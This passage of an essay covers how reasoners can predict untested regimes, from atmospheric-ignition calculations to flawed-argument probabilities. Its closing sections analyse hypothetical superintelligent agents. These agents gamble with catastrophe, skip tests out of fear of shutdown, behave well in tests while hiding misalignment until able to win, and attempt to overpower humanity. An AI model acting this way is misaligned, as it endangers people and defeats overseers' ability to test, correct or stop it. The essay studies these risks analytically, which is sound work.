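v / √(gL),

where v is its speed, L its length and g the strength of gravity. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship therefore makes the same pattern of waves at one fifth of the speed. But the friction between hull and water depends on v × L, which is 125 times smaller for the model. Froude measured the total drag on the model, worked out the friction separately, and scaled up only the rest. His small test was informative because he knew which effects would scale in which way.

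A test can miss a failure that appears only above some threshold. London's Millennium Bridge began to sway sideways under the crowd on its opening day in June 2000. When a bridge moves slightly, walkers adjust their steps to keep their balance, and this pushes it further. Engineers later found in trials that the bridge hardly moved until about 160 people were walking on it and that a few more made it sway badly, so a trial with 100 people would have found nothing wrong.

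Some thresholds produce measurable signs before they are reached. When Enrico Fermi's group built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, it added material layer by layer while counting neutrons. If each neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, one neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The rising count showed how close the reactor was to k = 1, where the reaction sustains itself.

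Some thresholds give no warning before they are crossed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a fault in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years. It appeared only in lists of more than about a billion entries, where the sum of two positions became too large for the variable that held it. The routine worked correctly on shorter lists, however close they came to the limit. But a careful reader of the code could have found the fault without running it, so a better reasoner would have done better than the testers here.

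The refrigerant gases called CFCs caused harm that was delayed and visible only at full scale. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in one of them and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. The harm came after industry had released millions of tons, which drifted into the stratosphere and freed chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974 from laboratory measurements of the reactions and evidence that the gases were building up in the air. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the ice in polar clouds. By then it was too late for a quick remedy, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years.

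A small trial can have large effects if the thing being tested can multiply. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometers off the coast. The virus reached the mainland by October, probably carried by flies, and spread across much of the country. A short trial may also fail to show whether something will spread. A population that grows by 2% per generation is about 20,000 times larger after 500 generations, but only 10% larger after five, which a rough count could easily miss.

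### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley of physicists designing the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not safely settle this with a trial explosion, because any explosion hot enough to be informative might have ignited the atmosphere.

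Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But Wiescher and Langanke point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Arthur Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had concluded they needed more experiments. The best-known version of the calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, but it isn't clear how closely the wartime reasoning matched the later version.

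The 1946 calculation compares two rates. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if

energy gained per second > energy lost per second.

To calculate the gain, the three physicists needed the energy from each fusion and the number of fusions. They took the energy to be 17.7 million electron volts, which follows from the masses of the nuclei. They had no measurement of how often fusion happens, so they assumed that it happened whenever two sufficiently energetic nuclei touched, which was almost certainly an overestimate. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They calculated the losses from the established theory of how electrons radiate as they pass nuclei. They also had measurements of neutrons and other particles striking nitrogen, which indicated that side reactions would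 add little.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. Another process, in which electrons pass energy to light, would widen this thin margin. No bomb could have produced the necessary heat anyway. To keep the reaction going, it would have had to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to about 100 billion degrees. Even with no energy wasted, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

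The physicists could reason ahead of experiment because they didn't need the exact value of the missing number. They only had to show that it was too small to matter, and the size of a nucleus gave them an upper limit. Drexler's wide margins work in a similar way. The report still ended with the caveats that some other way of burning remained a distant possibility and that the argument lacked satisfactory experimental support. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

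The experiment came next. In 1951 the physicist Alex Zucker was asked to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air, according to an account by Y-12, the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He and Harry Reynolds built a particle accelerator into the plant's old magnets and measured how often nitrogen nuclei react. They found that the reaction was too rare to be a credible threat. Their experiment was safe because a thin beam of nuclei can't heat the air. It tested the doubtful step in the argument without exploding a bomb. A test of this kind is probably the best thing a superintelligence could do in a similar position.

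In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, and ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the oceans. They found that an explosion spreading through the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it.

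The 1946 report was right about whether nuclear bombs would ignite the atmosphere, but Wiescher and Langanke note that it does not account for neutrons from the explosions turning atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a popular story, the physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at just under three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Bethe rejected it in 1976, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities, it is simply impossible."

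Bethe was right that a comparison of energy gains and losses doesn't produce a figure like three in a million. But someone deciding whether to explode the bomb also had to ask how likely it was that the comparison contained a mistake. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. If X is the disaster, and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Take a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it is, the risk is

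10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is ten thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly help:

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ |
| Stated risk falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of a flaw falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Risk if the argument is flawed falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁸ |

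According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the safety of particle physics. The paper objects that the chance that an estimate this low is wrong is much greater than the estimate itself.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic either. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine an argument that helped to clear the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which some people feared would create a form of matter that swallowed the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps and led to a risk estimate of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing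 an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

Physicists had been reassured by the survival of the Earth and other bodies under constant bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a gap in this argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

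A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why P(X|not A) matters so much, but it is also the hardest term to estimate. If it were one in a hundred million in the example, the report's original figure would be about right. Ord and colleagues don't think their formula rules out every act. No one can suggest how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their argument has more force when there is a specific mechanism to worry about, as there was with nitrogen.

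### Could a superintelligence reduce the risk?

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. A superintelligence could presumably remove nearly all the mistakes in the calculations by checking them several ways. It would also notice many effects that a human modeler might leave out.

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that it could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed, as it would if hot rock flowed there. Ord and colleagues call Kelvin's estimate a failure of theory because he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, but geologists have since concluded that his assumption about heat flow mattered more. A better reasoner could therefore have corrected Kelvin's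 main mistake without new physics. More thought is much less likely to help if the theory itself is wrong under the new conditions and no existing data show it.

It would also be hard to know that the chance of a flaw had become very small. To be 95% confident from past performance that fewer than one in ten million of its arguments are flawed, a reasoner would need about 30 million comparable arguments with no failures. A superintelligence might produce that many and check them against known answers, but those answers come from tested conditions, and its record there might not carry over to an untested one.

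A prediction is more reliable when independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A shared mistake would make a double failure much more likely. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

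The superintelligence could also reduce P(X|not A) by choosing an act that would do little damage if the argument failed. For example, a machine that needs an artificial chemical to copy itself is safer to release than one that needs only sunlight and air, though a designer could be wrong about that too. This may be the most reliable option, but it helps only if the superintelligence wants to limit the damage.

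### Knowing when a model no longer applies

If a reasoner could tell when it had left the range where its model holds, it could stop and run an experiment. To do so, it must recognize that the new conditions differ from those its data cover, and then judge whether the model fails in them.

It may be easy to see that a new case lies outside the tested range but hard to judge how much that matters. Suppose someone hangs weights of up to 10 newtons on a spring and finds that each newton stretches it by one centimeter. A weight of 15 newtons is clearly outside the data, yet ten different programs fitted to the measurements may all predict a stretch of 15 centimeters, even if the wire bends permanently at 14 newtons. Engineers often train several AI models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of extrapolation, but in that case there would be no disagreement to detect.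 Someone who knew about metals would expect the spring to have a limit but would still have to find out what it is.

Even how much a new case differs from existing data can be hard to judge. In 2025 Kangming Li and colleagues studied more than 700 tests in which AI models predicted the properties of materials with, for example, a chemical element missing from their training data. The models did well on many of the tests, and most of the supposedly unfamiliar materials turned out to closely resemble the training data in the ways that mattered. On the tests that did require extrapolation, more training data helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. Knowing that a material contained a new element was therefore not enough to predict whether a model would fail.

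The weather model FourCastNet, which had never seen a strong tropical cyclone, likewise gave no sign that its forecasts for such storms were wrong.

Language models can at least learn to answer "I don't know". In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The older model declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52%, got 26% wrong, and gave nearly as many correct answers. OpenAI's researchers argued that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only improve the score.

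This is encouraging, but people graded the models on questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers for an untested regime. A superintelligence could practice by hiding part of the existing data from itself, predicting it, and checking how often it was overconfident. This would probably improve its judgment a good deal, but the superintelligence would still have to assume that the hidden data resembled the untested conditions in the relevant ways.

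### Would a powerful agent cause accidents?

People draw opposite conclusions about a powerful AI agent that is indifferent to human welfare. Some think it would foresee disasters and so would not cause them by accident. Others think it would have to run dangerous trials or act on untested models to achieve anything new.

The optimistic inference requires more than intelligence. The information needed to foresee the disaster must already exist or be safe to collect, and the agent must notice when its model might fail and have a reason to avoid the disaster. It would have a reason to avoid igniting the atmosphere, since the fire would destroy its computers too. A disease that affected only people would harm it much less, unless it still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories. If it no longer needed them, it might foresee the deaths and go ahead anyway, in which case the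 disease would not be an accident from its point of view.

The agent may take large risks even if it would bear the harm itself. Suppose it has a 90% chance of reaching its goal, and a new technology would raise this to 95%, but developing the technology carries a one in a thousand risk of destroying everything, including the agent. If it goes ahead, its chance of success is

0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 94.9%.

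That is better than 90%, so it goes ahead. It would do so at any risk below about 5.3%, which most people would consider an outrageous gamble with the whole world. If the disaster would kill only humans, it would go ahead at any level of risk.

The pessimistic inference also assumes that the agent's goals require it to enter untested conditions, that it can't find a safe experiment like Zucker's, and that it can't wait. A patient agent with no rivals could spend centuries testing one component at a time in some remote place. But suppose a year of tests would remove the one in a thousand risk, while the agent expects a 1% chance that someone will shut it down during that year. Waiting would give it a 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94.1% chance of success, so it would do better to skip the tests. Fear of rivals or shutdown could therefore lead even a very careful reasoner to act recklessly.

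Small risks also add up. An agent that takes a thousand unprecedented steps, each with a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, has about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The agent may underestimate this risk, because it will tend to choose the plans that look best, and plans whose dangers it has overlooked look better than they are.

A more intelligent agent is less likely to be surprised by a disaster, but it does not always avoid the disasters it foresees. Its decision depends on what it would lose and how urgently it wants to act, and people might not like that decision even if the agent never made a mistake.

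### Success on the first try

Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence could build molecular machines with little or no trial and error. He also holds that humans will almost certainly fail on what he calls the first critical try at aligning a superintelligence, meaning giving it goals that are safe for them. These views can look inconsistent, because if reasoning is good enough to get an untested machine right, human researchers might be able to get an untested AI right, and if untested designs usually fail, the superintelligence's designs might fail too.

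Part of the reply is that the claims concern different reasoners. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that people could probably manage it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work. He argues that people don't have that textbook and can't write it in time. A much better thinker might need fewer attempts at either task.

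It is also easier to recover from a failed protein design. If the protein doesn't fold, the superintelligence has wasted some money and can order another, but people who make a serious mistake with an AI that can overpower them don't get another attempt. The AI may also behave well in tests because it predicts that it is too weak to win, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a protein. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. What people learn while the dragon is young and harmless has to work the first time on a dragon that can burn the city down. He imagined two dozen relevant changes between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Researchers might see early signs of twelve and think of another six in advance, but the remaining six could still kill everyone.

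His main critic in that discussion agreed that no test can remove all the risk, but denied that this makes failure likely. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there, so anyone who predicts that a safety method will stop working has to say which difference between the test and the real situation would break it. He accepted that an AI acting against its makers would be such a difference, because it could hide the problem until it was able to win. But he thought that if AI systems became more capable gradually, methods that had worked well so far would probably work for the next step too. Another critic had earlier agreed with Yudkowsky that the first critical try must succeed, but accused him of confusing this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful from the attempts before it, which that critic did not accept.

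The proponents' reply removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the claim about molecular machines. If the superintelligence succeeds because it can survive failed attempts, it is experimenting, and the comparison shows only that it might need fewer experiments. The reply also doesn't cover an attempt to overpower humanity. That would be an unrehearsed act for the superintelligence, because people who noticed a failed attempt would probably try to shut it down. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, even for an arbitrarily intelligent system. The superintelligence might not need to predict individuals, just as a chess master can beat a beginner without predicting every move, but the master knows the rules in advance and has played many beginners.

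A superintelligence would face a similar problem if it wanted to build a more intelligent successor that shared its goals. It might understand its own design far better than people understand theirs, and it could compare many small changes before making a large one. But it could not safely observe how the successor behaved with unchecked power before giving it that power, so it would then be relying on its own argument that the successor was safe.
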